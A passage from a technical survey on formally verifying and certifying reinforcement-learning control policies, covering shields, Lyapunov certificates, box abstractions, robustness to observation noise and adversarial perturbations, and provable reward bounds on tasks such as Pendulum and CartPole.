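The pendulum in these experiments also differs from Gymnasium's. The weaker motor can produce 1.02 times the maximum torque of gravity and the stronger one 8.15 times, so both can lift the pendulum directly from any angle. Gymnasium's motor cannot, because it produces at most about 40% of gravity's maximum torque. The box covers angles up to 12 radians in each direction, nearly two full turns. Since the only goal is at angle zero, a pendulum standing upright after one full turn still has to turn back. Under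 Gymnasium's reward it would already be upright, so following the certificate would lose reward.

A harder version of the pendulum task is closer to Gymnasium's. The motor is limited to a third of gravity's maximum torque, and the policy observes only the angle, so a second network has to estimate the full state. CT-BaB roughly doubled the certified region, from 6.3 to 12.2. That region has four dimensions, two for the pendulum and two for the errors in the estimate.

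The 8% for cart-pole is better than it looks, because volume shrinks quickly in four dimensions. A box a little over half as wide as the original in every variable would also have 8% of its volume. Gymnasium's CartPole starts with every variable within 0.05 of zero, and the box of possible starts has a volume of only 0.0001. The certified region is more than 10,000 times larger, but its volume alone doesn't show that it contains those starts. The two tasks also have different controls.

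On larger systems, the certified region is still very small. For the quadrotor that uses distance sensors instead of observing its full state, CT-BaB certified a region 164 times larger than before, but this covers only about 0.1% of the box.

A certified region can also be smaller than the set of states from which the policy succeeds. In simulation, Yang and colleagues' pendulum and quadrotor policies reached their goals from many states outside the certified region. This gap may not matter to a user who needs the guarantee only near the goal. If a user needs it from every standard start state, the policy may have to change until the proof covers them all, which could lower its return. Two studies of the same task can therefore report the effect of requiring a guarantee differently, one as lost reward over all start states and the other as lost coverage with an unchanged policy.

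Region sizes also depend on correct software. Yang and colleagues found that DITL's code had skipped part of the box for a six-variable drone. After DITL's developers corrected the code, training no longer succeeded on that system. CT-BaB later produced a verified policy for the drone.

### Inductive synthesis

Before these methods could verify neural policies directly, researchers avoided the problem by verifying a simpler policy. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, extract a short program from a trained network. This resembles VIPER's use of decision trees, but the search for the program includes the safety proof:

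1. Train a network in the usual way.
2. Search for a linear formula whose actions resemble the network's, with a heavy penalty for reaching unsafe states. One result for the pendulum was: torque = −12.05 × angle − 5.87 × angular velocity.
3. Look for a polynomial E that is positive at every unsafe state, zero or negative at every start state, and never increases under the formula. The states with E ≤ 0 then form a safe set that the formula can't leave.
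4. If no such polynomial turns up, try again with a smaller set of start states. Once a proof succeeds, repeat the search for the start states that remain uncovered. The final program has one branch per proof.

The program can replace the network or serve as a shield, which checks each of the network's actions before the system carries it out. The shield predicts the state that the action would lead to. If that state is in the safe set, the system carries out the network's action, and otherwise it uses the program's action.

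Zhu and colleagues tested this on 15 systems, with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each. Their CartPole lets the pole tilt further than Gymnasium's 12 degrees but gives the cart much less room. They measured performance by the number of steps needed to reach a steady state, so lower is better.

| | Pendulum | CartPole |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety limits | angle within 23° | pole within 30°, cart within 0.3 m |
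| Failures of the unprotected network | 60 | 47 |
| Interventions by the shield | 65 | 1,799 |
| Share of all decisions | 0.0013% | 0.036% |
| Steps to steady state, network with shield | 44.2 | 681.3 |
| Steps to steady state, program alone | 58.6 | 1,912.6 |
| Extra computing time with shield | 9.65% | 5.62% |

The program alone performed worse than the network, needing a third more steps on Pendulum and nearly three times as many on CartPole. With the shield, the combined policy prevented all failures, and the network still made nearly every decision.

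Zhu and colleagues conclude that their shields provide safety "without having to suffer a loss in performance". But they don't report how many steps the network takes to reach a steady state without a shield, and their overhead of a few percent covers only computing time. On Pendulum, any loss is confined to at most 65 of the 1,000 runs, because in the others the shield never intervened and the network behaved exactly as it would have without one. On CartPole, there were enough interventions that every run could have been affected.

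The low intervention rate on Pendulum may not be typical. In a separate test that varied the polynomial's degree, the shield intervened 40,542 times with degree 4 and 30,787 times with degree 8. The main test also used a degree-4 polynomial but had only 65 interventions, and Zhu and colleagues don't explain the difference. Even the highest count is only 0.8% of decisions, or about 41 per run.

Higher-degree polynomials can describe a larger safe set, so the shield blocks fewer harmless actions. With degree 2, Zhu and colleagues found no valid polynomial for the pendulum within two hours. A small certified region causes a shield to intervene unnecessarily, while for a Lyapunov-certified policy it means that the certificate doesn't cover some start states.

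Copying a network was also easier than training a program directly. When Zhu and colleagues limited the pendulum's torque, neither reinforcement learning nor random search found a safe linear formula. The researchers quickly found one by using the network as a guide. A safe linear formula therefore existed, but the first two methods had failed to learn it.

The proof covers a simplified pendulum, in which a polynomial approximation replaces the sine in the equations of motion. It doesn't strictly apply to the original pendulum unless the allowed disturbances are large enough to cover the approximation error.

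### Revel

Zhu and colleagues' shield protects a finished network, so the network can still fail during training. Revel, which Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020) presented in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, keeps every policy safe during training too. It starts from a hand-built safe program and repeats three steps:

1. Train a network to imitate the current program, which remains in place as a shield.
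2. Improve the network with reinforcement learning while the shield replaces any action not proved safe.
3. Fit a new program to the improved policy, splitting the state space into regions with a separate linear formula for each. The search considers only formulas that the verifier has proved safe.

The verifier uses a hand-built model that encloses the true dynamics, including upper and lower bounds on functions such as sine, and never has to analyse the network. The guarantee covers a fixed number of steps.

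Anderson and colleagues tested Revel on ten tasks with five training runs each. In Mountain Car, the car must not go over the top of the left-hand hill. In Pendulum, the angular velocity must stay within a limit. The performance measure is a discounted sum of costs, which is a discounted return with the sign reversed.

Revel matched or beat DDPG on seven of the ten tasks and did slightly worse on two. The DDPG baseline included a penalty for violations, so a conflict between reward and safety would have affected both methods. DDPG never broke the safety rule on Mountain Car but averaged 92 violations per training run on Pendulum. Constrained policy optimization, which is designed to keep the average level of violations below a limit, averaged 3.6 violations per run on Mountain Car and 9,906 on Pendulum. Revel's guarantee rules out such violations within its model of the environment.

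A version of Revel that never updated its initial shield did worse than the full version on four tasks. Mountain Car had one of the two largest differences, plausibly because a cautious shield cuts short the car's run-up on the left-hand hill. The same safety rule can therefore reduce reward much more with one verified shield than with another.

Anderson and colleagues don't report how often the shield intervenes, but they analyse how interventions affect learning. When the shield acts, the outcome doesn't depend on the network's proposed action, so the network learns nothing from that step. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove a bound on how far the learned programs fall short of the best one, and this bound grows with the probability of an intervention. Frequent interventions can therefore lower the return by making training worse, in addition to any reward lost during the interventions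 themselves.

Updating the shield took 5,315 seconds on Mountain Car, compared with 1,900 for training the network. On Pendulum, where the property is simpler, updating the shield took 113 seconds and training took 1,292.

The main reason for using programs has weakened since then. In 2020, Anderson and colleagues reported that leading verifiers couldn't verify any network from their tasks within half an hour. Verification now takes less than three seconds for each of CT-BaB's policies for cart-pole and the fully observed pendulum when the verifier starts from the training boxes, and the certificate covers an unlimited time horizon. But CT-BaB trains small networks specifically for verification, while Zhu and colleagues' pendulum network had layers of 240 and 200 neurons and was trained in the ordinary way. Marzari and colleagues note that a learned certificate is itself a network that must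 be verified, so it shifts the burden of verification without removing it. For a large network that already exists, verifying a small program and using it as a shield may still be more practical.

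## Robustness to noisy and adversarial observations

The proofs in the previous sections assume that the policy sees the true state. A real controller relies on sensor readings, and a policy that earns full reward when the readings are exact may lose much of it when they are slightly off. Jin and colleagues report that Trainify's policies lose less reward under noise than ordinary ones, because a small error usually leaves the state in the same box, where the policy takes the same action. If so, training for a proof would have a benefit that noise-free returns don't measure.

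### Noise, attacks and disturbances

Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Control Systems using Reward Martingales*, define observation noise precisely. The policy receives s + δ instead of the true state s, but the system still moves from s:

s′ = f(s, π(s + δ))

Here π is the policy, f gives the next state, and δ is the observation error, drawn at random at every step. An adversary instead chooses the δ within some limit ε that lowers the return most. A disturbance w of the dynamics leaves the observation correct but changes the next state, so that s′ = f(s, π(s)) + w.

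A policy can handle one kind of observation error well and another badly. Suppose the state is a single number x, the action u makes the next state x′ = x + u, and the reward is −x² per step. A cautious policy sets u to −0.2 times the observed x, and a strong policy sets it to −1 times the observed x. The table gives each policy's long-run average loss per step when errors are at most ε in magnitude, with random errors uniform between −ε and ε.

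| Error | Cautious policy | Strong policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random observation noise | 0.04ε² | 0.33ε² |
| Worst-case observations | ε² | ε² |
| Random disturbance | 0.93ε² | 0.33ε² |
| Worst-case disturbance | 25ε² | ε² |

The cautious policy is nine times better than the strong policy under random observation noise, because successive errors largely cancel out. But an adversary can add the same error at every step, and then both policies settle a distance ε from zero. The cautious policy is worse against disturbances because it corrects them slowly. It also has a lower return without any errors, about −2.8 from x = 1, compared with −1 for the strong policy.

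The difference between random and worst-case errors is also large on CartPole. If a policy balances the pole but doesn't correct the cart's position, a constant error of 0.005 radians (0.3 degrees) in its angle reading makes it hold the pole at a slight tilt. The cart then has to keep accelerating at about 0.05 units per second squared, and it leaves the track after roughly 495 steps. With an offset of 0.02 radians, it leaves after about 250. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 radians would typically move the cart by only about 0.13 units in 500 steps, and the limit is 2.4. A policy that also corrects the cart's position would resist a constant offset better, but an adversary could vary the offset.

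Existing proofs that allow for errors mostly concern disturbances. Jin et al. (2021) allowed disturbances on both the pendulum and Mountain Car. The pendulum proof still held when the angular velocity could be off by 0.1 at every step, but the search visited about 10,000 boxes instead of 1,100 and took 16 seconds instead of 2.

That proof also covers some observation errors. With Gymnasium's constants, one unit of torque changes the pendulum's angular velocity by 0.15 per step, so a disturbance of 0.1 has the same effect as a torque error of about 0.67. The proof still applies if wrong readings never change the torque by more than that. It doesn't cover a wrong reading that switches full torque from one direction to the other, because this changes the angular velocity by 0.6.

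On CartPole, any wrong action pushes the cart in the opposite direction, which changes the cart's next velocity by about 0.39 and the pole's next angular velocity by about 0.59. Jin and colleagues allowed disturbances of only 0.001 in each variable, and their search stopped at its limit of 10 million boxes. Even a complete proof for disturbances of that size would not cover a single wrong push.

### Trainify's noise test

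Jin and colleagues tested robustness by adding Gaussian noise to the state at 200 levels, starting from zero, with 20 repetitions at each. The standard deviation σ increased by a fixed amount per level: 0.0005 on Mountain Car and B1, 0.00125 on Pendulum, 0.005 on CartPole, 0.002 on B2 and 0.0003 on Tora.

As σ grew, both the Trainify policies and the baselines lost reward, but the Trainify policies lost it more slowly while the noise was fairly small. Jin and colleagues mention additional experiments in which larger boxes made the policies more robust, but they do not give the figures.

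The noise seems to be observation noise, although the paper describes it as added to the "actual states", which could mean a disturbance. The paper explains that a noisy state often falls in the same box as the true one and therefore gets the same action. This explanation only makes sense for observation noise, because choosing the same action would not reverse a disturbance that moved the pole.

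Much of the tested range is extreme. At level 50 on CartPole, σ is 0.25 radians, more than the 0.209 radians at which the pole counts as fallen, so the angle reading is nearly useless. On Mountain Car, σ at level 50 is 0.025 for both position and velocity. This is small compared with the length of the track, but it is more than a third of the car's top speed of 0.07. A car moving right at 0.02 would appear to be moving left in about one reading out of five. A good policy pushes in the direction of motion, so these errors can make it push the wrong way.

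The test also compares only one pair of trained policies per task, so it can't show how much robustness varies between training runs. The agreement across six tasks makes it less likely that the result is due to chance alone.

### How often noise leaves the box

The explanation in terms of boxes can be checked with a short calculation. Suppose that the true state is equally likely to be anywhere in a box of width d. Along one dimension, noise with standard deviation σ moves the observation out of the box with probability

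1 − [2Φ(d/σ) − 1] + (2σ/d)·[φ(0) − φ(d/σ)]

where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(z) is the area under it to the left of z. For small noise this is about 0.8·σ/d. To stay in the box, the observation must stay within its interval in every dimension, so with independent noise the probabilities of staying multiply. The table assumes the same ratio of σ to d in each dimension.

| σ as a share of box width | One dimension | Two dimensions | Four dimensions |
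| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| 0.1 | 8% | 15% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 63% | 86% |
| 1 | 63% | 86% | 98% |
| 2 | 80% | 96% | 99.9% |

Boxes can therefore absorb noise only if the noise is much smaller than the boxes, especially on CartPole, which has four variables. Jin and colleagues don't list the box widths of the Trainify policies, but their 2021 study gives widths for the same three Gymnasium tasks. The next table applies Trainify's lowest nonzero noise level to the finest and coarsest of those grids.

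| Task | σ at level 1 | Fine widths | Leaves the box | Coarse widths | Leaves the box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mountain Car | 0.0005 | 0.00001, 0.000001 | over 99.9% | 0.01, 0.001 | 41% |
| Pendulum | 0.00125 | 0.001 throughout | 97% | 0.01 throughout | 27% |
| CartPole | 0.005 | 0.001 throughout | over 99.9% | 0.01 throughout | 86% |

On the fine grids, even level 1 noise would almost always move the observation out of its box. On Mountain Car, σ at level 50 is 2,500 times the fine position width and 25,000 times the fine velocity width. Even on the coarse grids, level 50 noise would move the observation out of its box at least 99.7% of the time on all three tasks.

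Trainify's boxes may have been wider than these, but on Mountain Car its proof that the car reaches the hilltop limits their width. The velocity intervals around zero must have been at most 0.0035 wide from the start to avoid the loops described earlier.

If the noise test used one of the policies with this proof, the observed velocity fell outside its interval at least 63% of the time at noise level 7 and at least 94% of the time at level 50. The boxes could have covered much of the noise at the first few levels, but very little of it over most of the range.

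### Whether the action changes

Leaving the box is harmless if the neighbouring box has the same action. On Mountain Car, the policy may push right in thousands of adjacent boxes, which makes it insensitive to noise throughout that region. An ordinary network also takes one action over large regions, so it is insensitive to noise there too.

Zhang proposes the probability of staying in the same box as a measure of robustness and reports a proof that it rises with box width. The measure depends only on the grid, so a single box covering every state would score 100%, even though its policy could take only one action. Zhi and colleagues use a more informative quantity. For each action, they add up the probabilities that the noisy observation lands in each box with that action, so leaving a box counts only if the action changes.

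By that standard, boxes have no automatic advantage. Suppose a policy pushes right whenever x is positive. If zero lies on a box edge, a box-based version takes the same action as the original policy for every reading, so noise affects both equally.

With two variables, the boundary between pushing left and pushing right is usually slanted, and boxes turn it into a staircase. If the boundary is a line at 45 degrees, the staircase is about 41% longer, so noise much smaller than the boxes changes the action about 41% more often. Most of these changes reduce performance only slightly, because the two actions are nearly equally good close to a well-placed boundary.

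A similar result holds for continuous actions. Suppose an ordinary policy's torque rises by k for each unit of x, and the box version follows the same line in steps of height k·d. An error of size z crosses z/d box edges on average, and each crossing changes the torque by k·d. The average change is therefore k·z, the same as for the ordinary policy, but the boxes concentrate it in fewer decisions. With σ = 0.1d, the torque stays the same in 92% of decisions and usually jumps by k·d in the others. The average squared error is then about eight times that of the ordinary policy, so a system that tolerates many small errors but not a few large ones would do worse with boxes.

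Any real advantage of the Trainify policies must therefore come from the way training shaped them. Two explanations seem plausible:

- An ordinary network can learn narrow regions in which its action differs from that of the surrounding states. Small errors then switch the action back and forth. A policy trained on boxes can't have such a region narrower than a box.
- A policy trained on boxes never sees the exact state. Rounding to a box of width d leaves an error with a standard deviation of about 0.29d, so training already includes some imprecision, and the policy may learn to tolerate it.

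Both explanations require fairly wide boxes. Training a baseline with added observation noise of 0.29d could test them. If that baseline loses reward as slowly as the Trainify policy, the boxes aren't needed for robustness. Counting how often noise changes each policy's action would also show whether the Trainify policies choose more stable actions or just recover better from wrong ones.

### Precision and box edges

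Wider boxes keep more noisy observations in their original box but give the policy less information. On CartPole, keeping 90% of observations in their box at noise level 1 would require a width of about 0.15 in every variable. The whole range of allowed angles would then be less than three boxes wide. In the 2021 study, widths of 0.01 already reduced CartPole's return well below the baseline, so boxes wide enough for even the lowest noise level would be far too coarse. Pendulum tolerates coarse boxes better, since widths of 0.01 reduced its return by almost nothing in that study.

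Tian and colleagues found that wider boxes also reduced verification time, while widths of 0.01 in both variables could make it much longer. Wide boxes therefore suit a designer who needs a fast proof and some tolerance of noise, and only the return limits how wide they can be.

Near a box edge, the amount of noise hardly matters. Tian and colleagues assign each value x to a box by rounding down. The box's lower bound is

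L + ⌊(x − L)/d⌋·d

where L is the lowest possible value and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. With L = 0 and d = 0.1, a reading of 0.3999 belongs to the box from 0.3 to 0.4, and a reading of 0.4 belongs to the next one. For a state exactly on an edge, symmetric noise changes the box half the time, however small the noise is. At a corner where edges meet in all four CartPole variables, the observation stays in its assigned box only one time in 16.

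An adversary can push readings into the wrong box more often than random noise does. If each reading can be off by at most a tenth of a box width, random errors spread evenly over that range put the reading in the wrong box 5% of the time in one dimension and 19% in four. An adversary can do so whenever the state lies within that distance of any edge, which is true of 20% of states in one dimension and 59% in four. Trainify's noise test used only random errors, so it gives little indication of how its policies would fare against attacks. Zhang's measure has the same limitation.

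Boxes make it easier to verify a policy under worst-case errors. A verifier can list every box that an erroneous reading might fall into and query the network once for each. If the network outputs the same action for all of them, no allowed error can change the decision. Otherwise, the verifier can add transitions for each possible action and check the property again. A proof on this larger transition system would hold for every pattern of errors within the limit, including an adversary's. However, this method would need narrow error limits or wide boxes, because with the fine Mountain Car grid and errors of up to 0.0005, a single reading could fall into about 100,000 boxes.

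### Training with certified bounds

Another line of work keeps ordinary networks and bounds how far their outputs can change when the observation is off by at most ε. Interval bound propagation is the simplest way to compute such a bound. A layer first calculates Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights. If the inputs lie within r of a centre c, then the outputs lie within |W|r of Wc + b, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU then replaces any negative endpoint of these intervals with zero. Repeating this layer by layer gives an interval for each of the network's outputs.

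For a DQN policy, the outputs are the estimated values Q(s, a) of the actions. Suppose that on CartPole the estimated advantage of pushing right over pushing left is

4 × angle + angular velocity

and that both readings may be off by 0.02. The advantage can then change by at most 0.02 × (4 + 1) = 0.1. At an angle of 0.03 and an angular velocity of 0.01 the advantage is 0.13, so the policy certainly still pushes right. At an angle of 0.02 it is only 0.09, and an adversary can reverse the push by making both readings 0.02 lower.

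The bound is exact in this example because the advantage is a weighted sum. With hidden layers, interval arithmetic again ignores relationships between variables. For x between 0 and 0.5, ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) is always 1, but interval arithmetic gives a range from 0.5 to 1.5. It may therefore fail to certify a stable decision.

Zhi and colleagues cite three methods that use verification or worst-case analysis to make policies more robust. One is CARRL, which Lütjens, Everett and How introduced in 2019. For each action, CARRL computes a lower bound on the Q-value over every state the system could be in, given the observation, and picks the action with the highest lower bound. If pushing left has an estimated value of 10 but a lower bound of 4, and pushing right has an estimated value of 9 and a lower bound of 8, CARRL pushes right. When the observation is correct, this choice gives up 1 point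 of value by the network's estimate.

The other two methods change training. In 2020, Huan Zhang and colleagues analysed the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), in which an adversary alters what the policy observes but not the true state. They used this analysis to derive a penalty for policies that react too strongly to altered observations. In 2021, Oikarinen and colleagues introduced RADIAL, which builds verified output bounds into the training loss.

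For a DQN policy, a loss of this general kind has the form

L = L_RL + λ · average of max(0, c + U(s))

L_RL is the ordinary training loss. U(s) is an upper bound on how much any other action's value can exceed that of the normally chosen action when the reading is off by up to ε. If U(s) is negative, the action can't change. The constant c is the required safety margin, and λ is the weight of the penalty. In the CartPole example with an advantage of 0.13, U(s) is −0.13 + 0.1 = −0.03, so with c = 0.05 the penalty is 0.02. For continuous actions, the penalty can instead be an upper bound on the change in the action.

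Training can reduce the penalty by increasing the gap between the best action and the others, or by making the network less sensitive to its inputs. It can't remove the penalty everywhere, because any useful CartPole policy pushes left in some states and right in others, and a small error near the boundary between them can change the push.

### What robust training can cost

The earlier example with x′ = x + u shows how the penalty can reduce the noise-free return. Let the policy be u = −k times the observed x, with k between 0 and 1. An error of ε changes the action by at most k·ε, so a penalty on that change favours a small k. Starting from x = 1 without noise, the total loss is

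1/(k(2 − k))

which is lowest at k = 1. Adding a penalty of 1.78·k moves the best choice to k = 0.5. The certified change in the action is then half as large, and the noise-free loss rises from 1 to 1.33.

In return, the loss from random observation noise falls by two thirds, but the long-run loss against an adversary doesn't fall. A constant error of ε keeps the system at a distance of ε from zero whether k is 0.5 or 1, because the policy with k = 0.5 reacts less to each wrong reading but also corrects the resulting position less. A smaller certified change in each action can therefore lower the noise-free return without improving the worst-case return.

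A general bound connects stable actions to return, but it is loose. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the policy picks actions at random from a distribution, and that altered readings change this distribution by at most η in total variation distance. The loss in discounted return is then at most

η / (1 − γ)²

An agent that acts on one altered reading and on correct readings afterwards loses at most η/(1 − γ), because the values of any two actions differ by at most 1/(1 − γ). If readings are altered repeatedly, the discounted losses add up, which gives the other factor of 1/(1 − γ), as in the bound for state abstraction.

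With γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100 and the bound is 10,000·η, so the bound is informative only if altered readings change the probability of any set of actions by less than 1 percentage point. For a deterministic policy, η is 1 if an altered reading can change the action in even one state, so the bound is uninformative unless every action is certified. The bound supports penalising changes in the policy caused by altered readings, but it rarely gives a useful limit on a trained policy's loss.

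The certificates also apply to the network's outputs, which may be wrong about the task. CARRL's lower bound on Q limits how low the network's estimate could be under a different observation, but the action with the best estimate may still let the pole fall. Zhi and colleagues note that the three methods must rely on simulation to show improved robustness. In simulation, a weak adversary may leave a CartPole policy's return at 500 when a stronger one would lower it, so the return under attack is only an upper bound on the policy's worst-case return.

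## Proving a bound on the reward itself

Simulated attacks can't establish a policy's worst-case return, so several methods prove a lower bound on the return instead. These bounds cover different kinds of error, and only some are formal guarantees.

### Reward martingales

Zhi and colleagues bound the average return of a policy whose observations contain random noise. Their certificate, a reward martingale, is a function h that resembles the supermartingales for reaching a goal, but its main condition includes the reward. For an upper bound on the return, h must satisfy two conditions:

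- At every terminal state, where an episode ends, h lies between two fixed numbers K and K′.
- At every other state s, r + E[h(s′)] ≤ h(s). Here r is the reward for the step, and E[h(s′)] is the value of h at the next state, averaged over the noise.

A lower bound requires a second function that satisfies the same conditions with the last inequality reversed. The first function then gives an upper bound of h(s₀) − K on the average return from a start state s₀, and the second gives a lower bound of h(s₀) − K′.

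The upper bound comes from the sum of the reward collected so far and h at the current state. This sum starts at h(s₀) and, under the upper-bound conditions, never rises on average. When the episode ends, h is at least K, so the sum is at least the return plus K. The average return therefore can't exceed h(s₀) − K. The lower bound follows in the same way. Both arguments require episodes to have a finite average length and h to change by a limited amount per step.

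For example, suppose a car is d steps from its goal and loses 1 point per step. Noise makes it stand still in 20% of steps, and otherwise it moves one step closer. Let h(d) = −c·d, which is zero at the goal. The left side of the second condition is then h(d) − 1 + 0.8c. With c = 1.2, this is 0.04 below h(d), so the average return from d = 100 is at most −120. With c = 1.3, it is 0.04 above h(d), so the average return from there is at least −130. The true average is −125, compared with −100 without noise.

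The requirement of finite episodes matters on CartPole because a policy that balances the pole forever has no finite return unless the model includes the 500-step limit. Zhi and colleagues use the usual four state variables without a step counter, so their bounds presumably concern policies that eventually drop the pole because of noise.

### How tight the bounds are

Zhi and colleagues train neural networks as h, in a loop much like the one for Lyapunov functions. They check the conditions on a grid of states, with a safety margin to cover the states in between. They calculate this margin by assuming that a small change in state changes the action only slightly. CartPole and discrete Mountain Car policies violate this assumption where they switch between actions, and so do policies trained on boxes. Averaging over the noise smooths out these jumps, so a corrected proof may be possible, but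 the published one doesn't strictly cover such policies.

Zhi and colleagues tested the method on CartPole, Mountain Car, B1 and B2 and compared the bounds with the mean of 200 simulated episodes from each start state. The bounds enclosed the simulated means on all four tasks. The researchers call the fit tight, but they show the gaps only in plots and don't give numbers for them. On CartPole, the Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. For the angle, that is almost half the tilt at which the pole counts as fallen. On Mountain Car, more noise lowered the return but had no clear effect on the distance between the bounds.

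Training also uses the simulation results to decide how tight the bounds should be. It penalises an upper bound only if it is more than 0.1 above the best simulated return, and a lower bound only if it is more than 0.1 below the worst. If a noisy CartPole policy scored between 100 and 400 with a mean of 250, bounds of 100 and 400 would not be penalised. They would be correct, but the guaranteed average of 100 would be far below the policy's mean of 250.

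The table gives the total time for training and checking each bound. The unit is probably seconds, since the time limit was 60 minutes.

| Task and noise | Box policy, upper / lower bound | Ordinary policy, upper / lower bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CartPole, Gaussian, σ = 0.1 | 1,663 / 1,987 | 2,076 / 2,302 |
| CartPole, uniform, up to 0.2 | 1,310 / 1,616 | 1,427 / 1,658 |
| B1, Gaussian, σ = 0.3 | 546 / 670 | 623 / 1,036 |
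| B1, uniform, up to 0.5 | 577 / 856 | 647 / 1,225 |

Computing both bounds takes about an hour on CartPole with Gaussian noise. Box policies are faster to verify because the verifier can calculate the average over the noise exactly, whereas for ordinary networks it has to enclose the average with interval arithmetic. When the starting grid was twice as coarse, the search for an upper bound ran out of time on CartPole, B1 and B2.

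Zhi and colleagues also derive tail bounds, which limit the probability that the return lies beyond a threshold c. The bounds have the form α + β·exp(−γc²), where α accounts for unusually long episodes. The simulated frequencies stayed within the bounds, but the proof has a gap. It uses the change in the first step to bound the change over a whole episode, even though small changes can add up.

If a sum changes by at most 1 at each of n steps and doesn't rise on average, then by the standard inequality, the probability that it rises by λ or more is at most exp(−λ²/(2n)). For a rise of 50 over 500 steps, this bound is about 8%. The published argument corresponds to n = 1, which makes the bound practically zero. But a sum that is equally likely to move up or down by 1 at each of 500 steps rises by 50 or more in over 1% of cases.

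### Policy smoothing

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, consider an adversary that can adapt to everything that has happened so far. Their policy adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation, both in training and in use. The adversary may change the readings by any amounts ε₁, ε₂ and so on, as long as the whole episode stays within a budget B:

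√(‖ε₁‖² + ‖ε₂‖² + …) ≤ B

Suppose that the smoothed policy reaches a certain return with probability p when there is no adversary. Kumar and colleagues prove that under any attack within the budget it still does so with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ is the same bell-curve area as before and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The added noise partly hides the adversary's changes, because the same noisy readings could also have occurred without an attack. The proof shows that the worst case is no worse than spending the whole budget on one variable in the first reading. This shifts a single bell curve by B/σ standard deviations. If p is 99%, the guaranteed probability is 91% for B = σ, 63% for B = 2σ and 25% for B = 3σ.

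One can bound the average return on CartPole by applying the formula to the probabilities of scoring at least 1, at least 2 and so on up to 500, then adding the results. Kumar and colleagues estimate these probabilities from 10,000 episodes, which gives a statistical guarantee with 95% confidence. The method doesn't need a model of the physics or an analysis of the network.

The sample size limits what they can certify. At 95% confidence, their formula allows for an error of about 1.4 percentage points in each probability. Even if all 10,000 episodes scored 500, the guaranteed average would be 493 without an adversary, 443 for B = σ and 291 for B = 2σ.

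On CartPole, the smoothed policy's guaranteed average return was higher than the return an ordinary policy achieved under attack. The smoothed policy also did much better under attack than its guarantee. Kumar and colleagues leave open whether the bound is loose or their attack was too weak. The formula is exact for an artificial one-step game, but it ignores CartPole's physics, which may make the worst case much milder.

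Kumar and colleagues plot the CartPole returns but don't state in their main text how much smoothing lowers the return when nobody attacks. The loss could be large. In the earlier example, a constant 0.005-radian error in the angle reading uses a budget of 0.005 × √500, or about 0.11, over a full episode. To keep B/σ at 1 or below, the added noise must have a standard deviation of at least 0.11. A pole leaning by 0.05 radians would then appear to lean the other way in about a third of readings. The main CartPole policy takes the last five readings as input, so it can average out some of this noise.

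For Mountain Car, they used the continuous version but removed the penalty for force and gave a reward of 1 for reaching the goal within 999 steps. The bound is therefore on the probability of success, and it leaves out any performance lost to extra force caused by the noise.

A follow-up, *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023), searches for the lower bound on the average return by optimisation instead of deriving it from the distribution of returns.

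### CROP

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) limits the error in each reading to ε instead of setting a budget for the episode, so the total error over H steps is at most ε√H. From this it derives two bounds for a policy with added noise. (This is not the Wu whose verified driving and drone policies appeared earlier.)

The first bounds the average return. It takes the average without an attack and subtracts

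0.8 × (highest possible return − lowest possible return) × ε√H / σ

where 0.8 is a rounded value of √(2/π). The second bounds a percentile. The median return under attack is at least as high as the return at percentile Φ(−ε√H/σ) without an attack.

The next table applies these formulas to a policy for 500-step CartPole that scored 500 in all 10,000 test episodes. The CROP columns do not account for sampling error.

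| Error per reading | Total budget | Average, policy smoothing | Average, CROP | Median, CROP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05σ | 1.12σ | 431 | 54 | 500 |
| 0.1σ | 2.24σ | 245 | no useful bound | 500 |

The same policy and errors can thus produce guarantees of 54, 431 or 500, depending on the formula and on whether it bounds the average or the median. The median bound remains at 500 because failures in up to half of the episodes under attack don't lower the median.

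CROP's third bound covers every possible run from one start state in a deterministic environment. The policy averages its Q-values over many noisy copies of each reading and takes the action with the highest average. CROP uses the gap between the best and second-best averages to calculate how large an error in the reading must be to change the action. It then searches all the runs that errors of size ε could produce and takes the lowest return as the bound. If errors could change the action at 20 steps of a CartPole episode, there may be about a million runs to search, although CROP can prune some.

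Wu and colleagues applied CROP to nine kinds of trained policy on CartPole, a driving task and the Atari games Pong and Freeway. In the Atari games, the focus of their main discussion, no attack pushed the return below the certified bounds. The third bound often equalled the return under attack, so in those cases it could not have been higher. The average bound was much looser. Policies also tolerated different amounts of noise. On Freeway, noise with a standard deviation of up to 1.0 was usable, whereas most methods on Pong needed between 0.01 and 0.03. The return lost to smoothing on one task is therefore a poor predictor of the loss on another.

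### SMC-ES

Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026), in *SMC-ES*, rely on random tests to establish a bound on the return. Their method repeats the following steps:

1. Search for a policy that does well on a stored set of scenarios, each with a fixed start state and fixed disturbances. The search tries random changes to the network's weights and moves towards those that improve the results.
2. Set the return bound slightly below the policy's worst return on these scenarios.
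3. Test the policy on new random scenarios. If any return falls below the bound, or the policy breaks a safety rule, add that scenario to the set and go back to step 1.
4. Accept the policy and its bound after a long enough run of successes.

Curcio and colleagues set both the allowed error and the allowed chance of a wrong verdict to 1%. A successful test therefore gives 99% confidence that at most 1% of random scenarios lead to a return below the bound or to a safety violation.

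The number of tests this requires follows from a short calculation. If more than 1% of scenarios were failures, each independent test would succeed with probability below 0.99, and N tests in a row would succeed with probability below 0.99ᴺ. For this to be at most 0.01, N must satisfy

N ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(0.99) ≈ 458.2

so 459 consecutive successes are enough for one policy and one bound chosen in advance.

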